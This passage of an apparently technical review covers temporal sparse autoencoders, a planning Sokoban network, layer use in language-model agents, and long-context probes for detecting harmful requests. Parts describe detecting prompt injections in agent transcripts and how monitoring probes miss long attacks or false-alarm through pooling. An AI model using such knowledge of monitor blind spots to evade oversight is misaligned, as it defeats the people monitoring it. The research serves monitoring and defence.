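A contrastive loss then makes the high-level features steady. Training uses batches of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, each typically from a different text. If zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the high-level features at the later token of pair *i*, and *s* is cosine similarity, the loss is

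L_con = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)],

plus the same expression with the roles of the earlier and later tokens exchanged. It is low when a token's features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. For example, with two texts in the batch, a similarity of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to the other text gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. Features that are always active would therefore not help, although they would be perfectly steady.

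Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was allowed 20 active features per token. The baselines were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also contains a smaller dictionary that must reconstruct the activation on its own, but it has no contrastive loss.

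The smoothness score is the largest jump in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activation, so lower scores mean steadier features. On Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the corresponding part of the Matryoshka SAE. The low-level features were less steady than their Matryoshka counterparts (0.15 against 0.12), and the two dictionaries as a whole scored about the same (0.13 against 0.14). The contrastive loss seems mainly to have sorted steady and unsteady features into separate groups.

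Probes on the new features predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on the baseline SAEs. Both did about equally well at predicting parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, the most active features mostly changed at the boundaries between texts. A few stayed active in the next text, which they take as a sign that the model retains earlier context.

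A training loss that rewards features for staying steady across tokens could produce features that are steadier than anything in the model. A Temporal SAE's encoder limits this risk because it receives one activation at a time, so it can keep a feature active only if each activation contains something to detect. But the loss can still favour a direction that the model never uses, because a direction that distinguishes one document from another would lower the contrastive loss whether or not it affects what the model writes.

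Steering provides some evidence against this worry. Across 30 features, adding high-level directions to the model's activations changed the content of its text while keeping it more coherent than the baselines did. A language model graded the results, and people checked the grades. However, these results don't show that the model normally uses the directions to keep track of a subject.

The form of the loss also matters. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring tokens, probe accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question, and the high-level features became less smooth. Comparing each token with a randomly chosen one up to 25 positions back, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised accuracy for the question by 11 points and lowered it for parts of speech by 10. Even this version compares tokens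 only a sentence or two apart.

The study comes closest to conversations when it analyses human judgements about pairs of assistant replies. Features for formal language and quotations were more active in the rejected replies, which led the researchers to notice that these replies were longer. A word count would have shown the same difference, but someone would first have had to think of checking length.

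### A timescale for every feature

Dividing the dictionary in advance means deciding how many features should be steady. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training set a separate timescale for each one. The encoder produces a sparse activation aₜ as usual, but the decoder receives a running average of it:

hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ.

Each feature has its own λ and a state, hₜ. When the feature receives no new activation, a fraction λⁿ of the state remains after *n* tokens. The state halves in ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens, which is about 7 tokens for λ = 0.9, 69 for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. Luo and colleagues cap λ at 0.999, so a feature could in principle have a half-life of more than a page.

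The learned values are far lower. For Pythia-160M, the median is about 0.13, so 87% of the state is gone after one token. Even the 95th percentile, about 0.44, gives a half-life of less than one token. Among the examples of slow features, the highest value for Pythia is 0.70, a half-life of two tokens, for a feature about ethnic diversity and discrimination. The highest for Gemma 2 2B is 0.92, a half-life of eight tokens, for a cosmology feature.

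The length of the training sequences doesn't explain this. Most runs used sequences of 256 tokens, and increasing the length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. Model size made more difference. The median was 0.34 for Pythia-12B, which has about 75 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M.

A learned λ shows how much averaging across tokens helps reconstruction, not how long the model holds a concept or goal. λ can be low even for a lasting concept, because it controls both how fast the state rises and how fast it falls. With λ = 0.99, a feature that suddenly becomes fully active would need 69 tokens to reach half its strength, and reconstruction would be worse in the meantime. If the model's activations contain the topic at every token, the SAE can also detect it at each token without carrying it forward.

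Luo and colleagues also measured persistence more directly, using standard SAEs. After a feature was active, they checked how strongly later activations still pointed in its direction, compared with the average token. The effect was still clear after 512 tokens in ordinary documents, but disappeared well before that in a control made of sentences from different documents. According to their fitted curves, about 23% of the effect at one token remained after 100 tokens in ordinary documents, compared with less than 2% in the control. The method used no smoothing, so this is good evidence that the persistence is in the model's activations. The persistence could still come from text that keeps returning to its subject.

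### What the running average adds

As Luo and colleagues point out, smoothness is weak evidence here, because the state of a Persistent SAE can stay active when the current activation contains no trace of the concept. The averaging makes the states smooth. On Gemma, the states of the slowest 1% of features scored 0.03 for smoothness (lower is smoother), but their activations before averaging scored 0.26, worse than those of a standard SAE.

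In a text made of single sentences from four subjects, the average similarity between states of the same slow features was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. This gap was 0.03 before averaging, and 0.14 for the high-level features of a Temporal SAE.

Steadier features might also explain less of the activation. Luo and colleagues tested this by running each decoder on only its 20 largest inputs, then on all of them. The extra inputs matter because the running average leaves around 500 features slightly active at any time. The table shows the percentage of variance explained.

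| Dictionary | Pythia, 20 largest | Pythia, all | Gemma, 20 largest | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 92.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| Temporal SAE | 92.2 | 92.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
| Persistent SAE | 92.1 | 93.3 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 23.8 | 91.3 | 29.4 | 62.3 |

With 20 inputs, the Temporal and Persistent SAEs do only modestly worse than the standard one, explaining slightly less on Pythia and about three points less on Gemma. Temporal Feature Analysis does much worse because its predicted part uses thousands of features at once, which also makes it hard to interpret. Longer training might help, since its attention module has about a billion parameters and Luo and colleagues trained it on the same 500 million tokens as the much smaller SAEs.

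Their comparison also raises doubt about how reliably the Temporal SAE separates high-level from low-level features. In their version for Pythia, the high-level features were less smooth than the low-level ones, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues found. On Gemma, the high-level features were smoother, as intended. The two groups weighted the parts of the reconstruction loss differently, so the separation may depend on details like this.

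A researcher could also take a finished SAE and average its features over time. Luo and colleagues tried this on Gemma, with texts that joined passages on different subjects. They used a probe to identify the current subject from a given share of the features. The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features gave an AUC of 0.80, while a random 1% from a standard SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9, gave 0.64. With all the features, the averaged SAE did better, at 0.91 compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. Its reconstruction explained only 25% of the variance, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the subject. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the information in a small group of features that a person could inspect.

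Slow features are somewhat harder to inspect than fast ones. A language model described Gemma's features and then predicted their activity from the descriptions, scoring 0.79 on slow features and 0.89 on fast ones. Fast features respond to fixed strings, such as a command for creating a database table. Slow features are more active on punctuation and conjunctions and have looser descriptions, such as "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts".

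### An agent's run, read by another model

Of these three designs, only the one by Luo and colleagues was tested on agent transcripts. They used runs by Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with bank accounts, travel bookings or office documents. The agent may encounter a prompt injection, which is a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a tool result. The researchers kept only injections that the agent had not carried out, because a completed attack would be easy to recognise from the agent's actions.

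The researchers then ran the transcripts through Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor. They trained probes to detect an injection at the last token of the untrusted text and applied them, unchanged, up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

The running average can't have preserved the signal over that distance by itself. Even with the cosmology feature's λ of 0.92, only about 1% of a state is left after 50 tokens. Unless some features have a much higher λ, they must have become active again at later tokens, which Luo and colleagues think is likely part of the explanation. This would mean that Gemma's own activations still contained the signal, a more interesting result than a slowly fading average. The later text may also have revealed the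 injection, for example if the agent commented on the suspicious instruction.

They then ran a causal test. After each transcript, they asked Gemma whether it should be flagged for prompt injection, and added a direction built from the slow features to the activation at the last token of the question. This shifted Gemma's answer as expected at all distances, and by more than directions from the other SAEs did. Llama had finished acting before Gemma read anything, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show what Llama represented or why it ignored the instruction.

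To test whether a feature holds a goal, a researcher would have to run the experiment on the model that is acting as the agent. The researcher could state the goal once, let the agent work through several thousand tokens that don't mention it, and check whether the feature is still active. If the feature holds the goal, suppressing it at that point should make the agent lose track of the goal, while suppressing an equally active but unrelated feature should not.

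### Chunks instead of tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) that the token is the wrong unit. A reconstruction loss for single tokens rewards capturing wording and formatting as much as meaning, and all three compete for the same limited capacity. A feature that seems to detect backtracking in a model's reasoning may really respond to the word "wait". It would then also respond to "wait by the entrance" and miss a change of plan expressed in other words.

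Their SAEs encode the average activation of a chunk, a run of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. If chunk A has *n* tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ, its average is

μ_A = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n.

They compare three training targets, where ŷ(μ_A) is the SAE's output for chunk A and B is the neighbouring chunk in the same document:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average, with the loss ‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_A‖².
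- Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour's average, with the loss ½(‖ŷ(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖ŷ(μ_B) − μ_A‖²).
- Joint-Chunk does both, with weights of 0.8 for the chunk itself and 0.2 for its neighbour in the main experiments. Only half of the dictionary contributes to predicting the neighbour.

The subject of one chunk helps to predict the next, but its exact words rarely do. Cross-Chunk therefore favours features that represent subject matter, without explicitly requiring them to be smooth.

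Wang and colleagues trained all three on activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and a budget of 128 per chunk. They used a billion tokens from the Pile. As baselines they trained a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same text, with 128 features per token.

A language model reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, using ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. This was true of 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features, 17.2% of the BatchTopK features, and 16.8% of the Temporal SAE features. Token-level training therefore seems to favour surface features, and by this standard, the contrastive loss did not correct that.

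The difference was largest in the test for backtracking. After the researchers removed words such as "wait" from passages but kept the change of plan, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the passages, while both baselines detected less than 5%. On the original passages, though, the Temporal SAE was the best at detecting the various kinds of reasoning. A token-level feature may be enough for monitoring when the familiar words are present.

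Another test measured how well an SAE could match a chunk to its partner from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two chunks shared little wording. Cross-Chunk ranked the partner in the top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk was trained on a similar task, so the result is better evidence that the training worked than of how the model works.

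### What an average leaves out

Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages, but this is not comparable with the percentages for single tokens because averaging removes most of what distinguishes one token from the next. Wang and colleagues report Cross-Chunk's explained variance as a fraction of the 68% that an ordinary neural network achieves on the same prediction task, so a perfect score would still leave about a third of the neighbour's variance unexplained. They argue that this scaling is the fair way to compare SAEs with different tasks. It measures how well each SAE performs its own task, but not how much of the model's activity at a given token the features account for.

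The training procedure also has a drawback for studying agents. Wang and colleagues ran the model on each chunk separately, so that information from neighbouring chunks couldn't make the prediction task easier. This also removes everything the model would have carried over from earlier text. If an agent received its goal 10,000 tokens ago and nothing in the current chunk reveals it, the goal can't appear in these activations. The SAEs learn what a passage of up to 512 tokens is about, which may not include the information a model retains during a long run.

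As a causal test, Wang and colleagues added each of 1,000 feature directions to the model's activations while it wrote. A language model judged whether the text moved towards the feature's described meaning and remained coherent. Mean-Chunk scored best. For each feature, they counted only the result from the most effective strength of the added direction, which probably raised every method's score. None of the transcripts came from agents, and the training text was the same kind of general text that had produced an unhelpful dictionary for the web agent.

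For conversations, the turn is a more natural unit than a fixed-length chunk. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train SAEs to reconstruct the average activation over one human or assistant turn. A language model judged that the resulting features described the general character of a turn more completely than token-level features did.

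Der and colleagues also report that attribution graphs become much simpler, since the number of active features no longer grows with the number of tokens. If there are 200 active features per turn instead of per token, a run of 100,000 tokens in 50 turns has 10,000 active features instead of 20 million. But the average over a turn's tokens doesn't depend on their order, so it can't show that an agent began the turn with one plan and ended it with another. A researcher who finds the important turn in such a graph would still have to examine that turn's tokens to see where the change happened.

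## Planning across time steps: a Sokoban network and language-model agents

The clearest case so far of researchers following a mechanism across an agent's steps is a small network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Researchers can follow the network's plan as it changes from step to step. The network isn't a language model, which raises the questions of what made this work possible and whether language-model agents offer the same conditions.

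### The game and the network's memory

A standard level is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes any box in the way, but cannot pull one. A box in a corner stays there, so one push can make a level unsolvable.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. It learned by trial and error, losing 0.1 points for each move and earning 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for each level it finished. The training was "model-free", meaning the network had no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance.

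A transformer stores new keys and values for every token, but the DRC has a memory of fixed size that it keeps updating. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. For every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each round is called a tick. In each layer, a tick updates two arrays, c and h:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j,

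h ← o ⊙ tanh(c),

where ⊙ multiplies numbers at the same square and channel. The layer computes f, i, j and o from the current board, its own previous h and the h of the layer before it. After the third tick, a final part of the network turns h into a move. The arrays then carry over to the next move, so anything the network has worked out that isn't visible on the board has to be in them.

### Reading planned moves

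Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in c. For every square, they asked which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never, and can be determined from the rest of the game.

Bush and colleagues gave each linear probe only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the board itself. That is a weak baseline, because a linear probe can't work out a route from one square, but the result does show that the network brings information from the rest of the board to that square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the plan for a square seems to be stored in the memory at that square. When the researchers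 drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for two billion moves and tested similar probes on hard levels. The probes' F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. These figures exclude the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

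### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added probe directions to c to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, with random directions of similar size as a control. The table shows success rates in percent.

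| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probe directions still did much better, especially in layer 3. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of 25 handmade ones, so they are less varied than 200 separately designed levels would be.

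Taufeeque and colleagues tried single changes on ordinary hard levels. They raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed minimum, much as activation capping does for a persona, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5%. Even by this lenient count, the rate for the agent's own direction was only 20.7%.

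### What extra time does

The DRC solves more levels if it can update its memory before it has to move. Taufeeque and colleagues showed it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. During the extra steps, the plan the box probe read became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

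This helps to explain why the trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level. When a circle began, the probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at similar times outside circles. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

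The researchers also replaced the agent's circles with the same number of waiting steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps. This behavioural test alone suggests that the agent circles to gain time. The probe also shows that the network's plan improves during that time, which the moves would not reveal.

### Channels that store a path and kernels that extend it

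A probe can find a plan without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of h. They found 59 "path channels", most of which represent a single direction. If a channel for pushing boxes right is active at a square, the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square.

The network builds a path with kernels, which are small grids of weights that connect each square to its neighbours. The process has four parts:

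1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same extension kernels carry these back along a path that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets another route emerge.
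4. Where two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until one wins.

Short-term channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will move right across a square and another will later move down from the same square. A long-term channel stores the downward push while the active short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the stored push moves into the short-term "down" channel. This explains, in terms of particular weights, how a decision made at one step takes effect many steps later.

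To test the account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. The rate was nearly 100% for the channels that hold only the next action, but those are so close to the output that the result is weak evidence about planning.

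The mechanism also implies that the network could choose the longer of two routes. It usually picks the shorter one because that route's two ends normally meet first, but nothing in the mechanism measures length. To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the agent took the shorter route.

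On boards much larger than those in training, the activations representing the path faded before the path was complete. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25, but a larger factor could make the activations chaotic.

### What remains unexplained

Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, so the explanation isn't specific to one network. It is incomplete, however. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. The test of how walls weaken a path gave mixed results. Making the negative values positive kept the neighbouring part of the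 path active in 85% of cases for long-term channels, but only 49% for short-term ones.

Whether the network searches depends partly on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, but had low confidence in this conclusion. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of a path acts somewhat like a value, and that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The experiment with the unfinished routes supports only a loose version of this argument, because a path's strength doesn't include a penalty for its length.

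### Four conditions that helped

The network was small enough for people to look at every channel. With thousands of channels per layer, they would have needed an automatic method to choose which ones to inspect, and might have missed the pattern.

The researchers also knew the environment completely. The rules never change, the board shows everything that matters, and a solver can find the best solution. This let them design levels with exactly two routes and replay a level with a single change. The closed-system assumption holds here. Stationarity also holds better than on the web, because a square is still the same square after the agent moves.

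A Sokoban plan maps onto the squares of a board, so the recorded game gives the correct label for every square, and a person can quickly see whether the predicted arrows make sense. This mapping may have mattered most, because the researchers could use it to decide what to look for and where.

Finally, the memory is explicit, with a fixed size and place, so researchers can erase it or write a new path into it. The same kernels update it at every tick, so an explanation of one update can cover the whole game, and composition doesn't require a new graph for every step. But a network can represent a plan without such a memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a network that starts afresh at every move, which suggests that memory mainly helps to explain how a plan lasts.

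### Layer use in language-model agents

For language-model agents, researchers have so far made much less specific measurements. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, asked whether a model uses its deeper layers more in later turns of an agent's run. The question comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), who found that the second half of the layers in Llama 3.1 70B mostly refined the prediction of the current token. Skipping one of these layers at earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens. Harder maths problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift the computation to deeper layers.

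Cui and Luo had a strong model generate complete runs in research, coding and table tasks. They then measured the layers of four open models as these read the runs. Their first measure skips layer *s* and records the effect on a later layer *l*:

E(s, l) = max ‖Cₗ − C̃ₗ‖ / ‖Cₗ‖,

where Cₗ is what layer *l* normally adds to the residual stream, C̃ₗ is what it adds after the skip, and the maximum is over positions in the text. If the skip changes a contribution of length 10 by a vector of length 4, the effect is 0.4. A related measure records how much a skip at earlier tokens changes the predictions for later ones.

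In the first turn of a coding run, the layers of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had mostly weak, local effects. By the fourth turn, many more pairs of layers affected each other, and roughly layers 10 to 45 of 48 had become much more important for later predictions.

The second measure is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the existing residual stream. Cui and Luo interpret a positive value as the layer strengthening what is already there, a negative value as correcting it, and a value near zero as adding something new. The sign changed more often between layers in turn 5 than in turn 1, which they interpret as more frequent correction. Csordás and colleagues warn that this interpretation is rough, because a layer can erase one thing and add another at the same time.

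The third measure, effective depth, estimates how far through the network a computation settles. One version finds the layer after which the cosine similarity stays positive. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the provisional prediction comes reasonably close to the final one, measured by KL divergence or by overlap between the five most likely tokens. The table gives the results as a percentage of the model's layers, with ranges across the three kinds of task.

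| Model | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, both versions | 40–42 | 92–94 | 94–98 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 28–74 | 67–78 | 78–89 |
| Minimax-M2 | 26–47 | 89–94 | 100 |

Cui and Luo conclude that Qwen and Minimax form the general direction of an answer early but need nearly all their layers to settle the output. This may be true, but it isn't specific to agents. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used the same measures on single questions and got effective depths for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct of 92–95% with KL divergence and 95–97% with top-five overlap. They also report that the measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the KL version gave layer 20 on one dataset, layer 1 on another and layer 24 on a third. Cui and Luo's agent table gives no separate values for early and late turns,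 so it isn't evidence that depth increases during a run.

### Planning, or just a longer prompt

The evidence for a change during a run therefore comes from comparing turns. Later turns have longer prompts, because each prompt includes everything before it. Longer prompts tend to raise the first measure, which is a maximum over positions. Suppose each position has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a strong effect, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 63% in a text of 1,000 tokens and over 99.9% in one of 10,000. The map of effects would look denser in later turns even if the model processed each token the same way.

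The content also changes between turns. The first turn may contain only a request, while the fourth may also include code, error messages and tables. Processing these could involve more layers, regardless of where they appear in a run.

Cui and Luo found the pattern in two separate subsets of the runs, so it probably doesn't depend on a few unusual examples. They also found it both when Minimax processed runs it had generated and when Qwen processed the same runs, so it doesn't require a model to process its own text. However, they report no control that separates the turn number from the length or content of the prompt.

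*ProgramDistill* (2026), a behavioural study of coding agents, shows one way to control for length. Agents did worse on tasks that required more interdependent repairs, but these tasks also had longer prompts. Among runs with similar prompt sizes, performance still tended to fall as the number of interdependent repairs grew. To control for length when measuring layer use, a researcher could pad the first turn with unrelated text until it is as long as the fourth, as Ding and colleagues did with filler in their study of persona drift. Padding with code and tool output from another task would also control for the type of content.

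The results on single questions give some reason to suspect length or content. If harder reasoning alone made models use more layers, they should have used more on difficult maths problems, but neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found this. However, they studied different models, and maths problems may not make the same demands as an agent's task.

Even with perfect controls, greater use of deep layers wouldn't show that an agent is planning. The layers could be retrieving an earlier result or formatting a tool call. In Sokoban, researchers had evidence of planning because they could read a particular future move from the network's memory, change it and see the agent act differently. Cui and Luo's measures don't identify any future action, so they can't be tested this way.

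### Which conditions language-model agents lack

Language-model agents clearly don't meet the first condition. Qwen3-30B has over 20,000 times as many parameters as the DRC, so nobody could inspect all its channels by hand. Agents often don't meet the second condition either, since a live website can change without notice. But this depends on the task. A coding agent working in a sealed copy of a project comes much closer to having a fully known environment.

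A harder problem is that a language-model agent's plan doesn't map onto a fixed set of squares, as a Sokoban plan does. If the plan is "find the failing test, then repair the function it calls," the agent may not know which function to repair until it has run the test. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a step of the plan, and the model may divide the task differently.

Memory is a partial exception. An agent's stored keys and values are explicit enough for researchers to edit, as Beckmann and Butlin did with a persona. But they grow in number with every token, and a plan could be spread over thousands of positions. Agents that get a fresh prompt at every step also lose their stored keys and values.

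Studying a language model that plays Sokoban through text would help show which of these gaps matters most. The environment would be fully known and the correct plan would still map onto a board, but the network would be large and its memory would be spread over tokens. If probes could read the model's plan and edits could change it, the main obstacle for other agents would probably be their open-ended tasks. If these methods failed, the size of the model or the form of its memory would be the more likely cause.

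## Probes trained on short texts and used on long ones

Researchers first detected a plan in the Sokoban network with probes, and later traced it to particular weights. Teams that monitor language models in use often rely on probes without explaining the mechanism. They train a probe to recognise harmful requests or lies, then apply it to every conversation with almost no extra computation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, claims only that such probes measure how well a linear boundary separates classes of activations at a given layer.

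Researchers often train probes on short texts because long ones produce enormous amounts of activation data. This makes the probes difficult to use on conversations and agent runs, which can be hundreds of times longer.

### One request in a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without flagging legitimate security questions such as how a well-known data breach happened. Almost all of the 3,175 training examples were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

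The long test prompts combined a harmful or harmless request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

The probes score each token from its activation at a layer halfway through the network. They then combine these scores into one number for the whole prompt, which is called pooling, and raise an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set this threshold using short prompts.

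### Averages and maxima

Suppose a probe scores each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request at 5 and every other token at 0. The mean score is 0.5 in a text of 200 tokens but only 0.001 in a text of 100,000, which no sensible threshold would separate from ordinary variation.

Taking the maximum keeps the score at 5 whatever the length, but it also keeps the worst accident. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 200 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.2% of the time. For 100,000 tokens, the chance is

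1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the false-alarm rate per token would have to be about 1 in 10 million. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but neighbouring activations are similar, so real false alarms probably cluster and affect fewer texts.

Attention-weighted pooling lies between the mean and the maximum. The probe learns a second score aⱼ for each token, which determines how much the token's first score sⱼ counts:

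pooled score = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

If *a* is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The pooled score is then 4.7 in the 200-token text but only 0.14 in the 100,000-token text, because the long text has enough harmless tokens to outweigh the harmful ones. If *a* is 10 for the harmful tokens, the score in the long text is still 4.1. As the gap in *a* grows, the pooled score approaches the maximum token score.

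Another compromise is to average the scores over every window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The 20-token request still scores 5, while a single stray token with a score of 5 contributes only 0.5 to the average. But a text of 100,000 tokens has almost as many windows, so the risk of a false alarm still grows with length. The window's length also has to suit the request, since a window of 40 tokens would halve the request's score.

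Kramár and colleagues combined the two ideas in their preferred probe, which computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the maximum over windows. Another design, MultiMax, gives each token several scores, takes the maximum of each score across tokens, and adds these maximums.

### Results by length

The table shows error rates in percent for five probes trained on short prompts, one probe also trained on long prompts, and two language models that read the text. The "missed" rates are for attacks, and the "flagged" rates are for harmless prompts. The harmless multi-turn conversations are all about security, which makes them harder to classify than the other harmless prompts.

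| Method | Short, missed | Long, missed | Multi-turn, missed | Short, flagged | Long, flagged | Multi-turn, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Windowed attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
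| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The mean and attention probes fail on long attacks, as expected from the example. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because length dilutes its scores on all long prompts. Probes that take a maximum have the opposite problem and flag too many harmless prompts. A version of MultiMax with 20 separate scores flagged 82% of the long ones.

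Windowed attention does well on both kinds of long prompt. However, Kramár and colleagues singled it out after comparing test results, so its figures may be slightly optimistic. Judging by the percentages, the test also included only about 231 long attacks and 61 harmless multi-turn conversations. An automated search over some 2,500 designs found a probe with similar results, but the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so its success is weaker evidence that a probe trained only on short texts can handle long ones.

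Training on long prompts also solved the problem for ordinary attention pooling, presumably because the probe learned to give harmless tokens much less weight. But this made training 22 times as expensive, since the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

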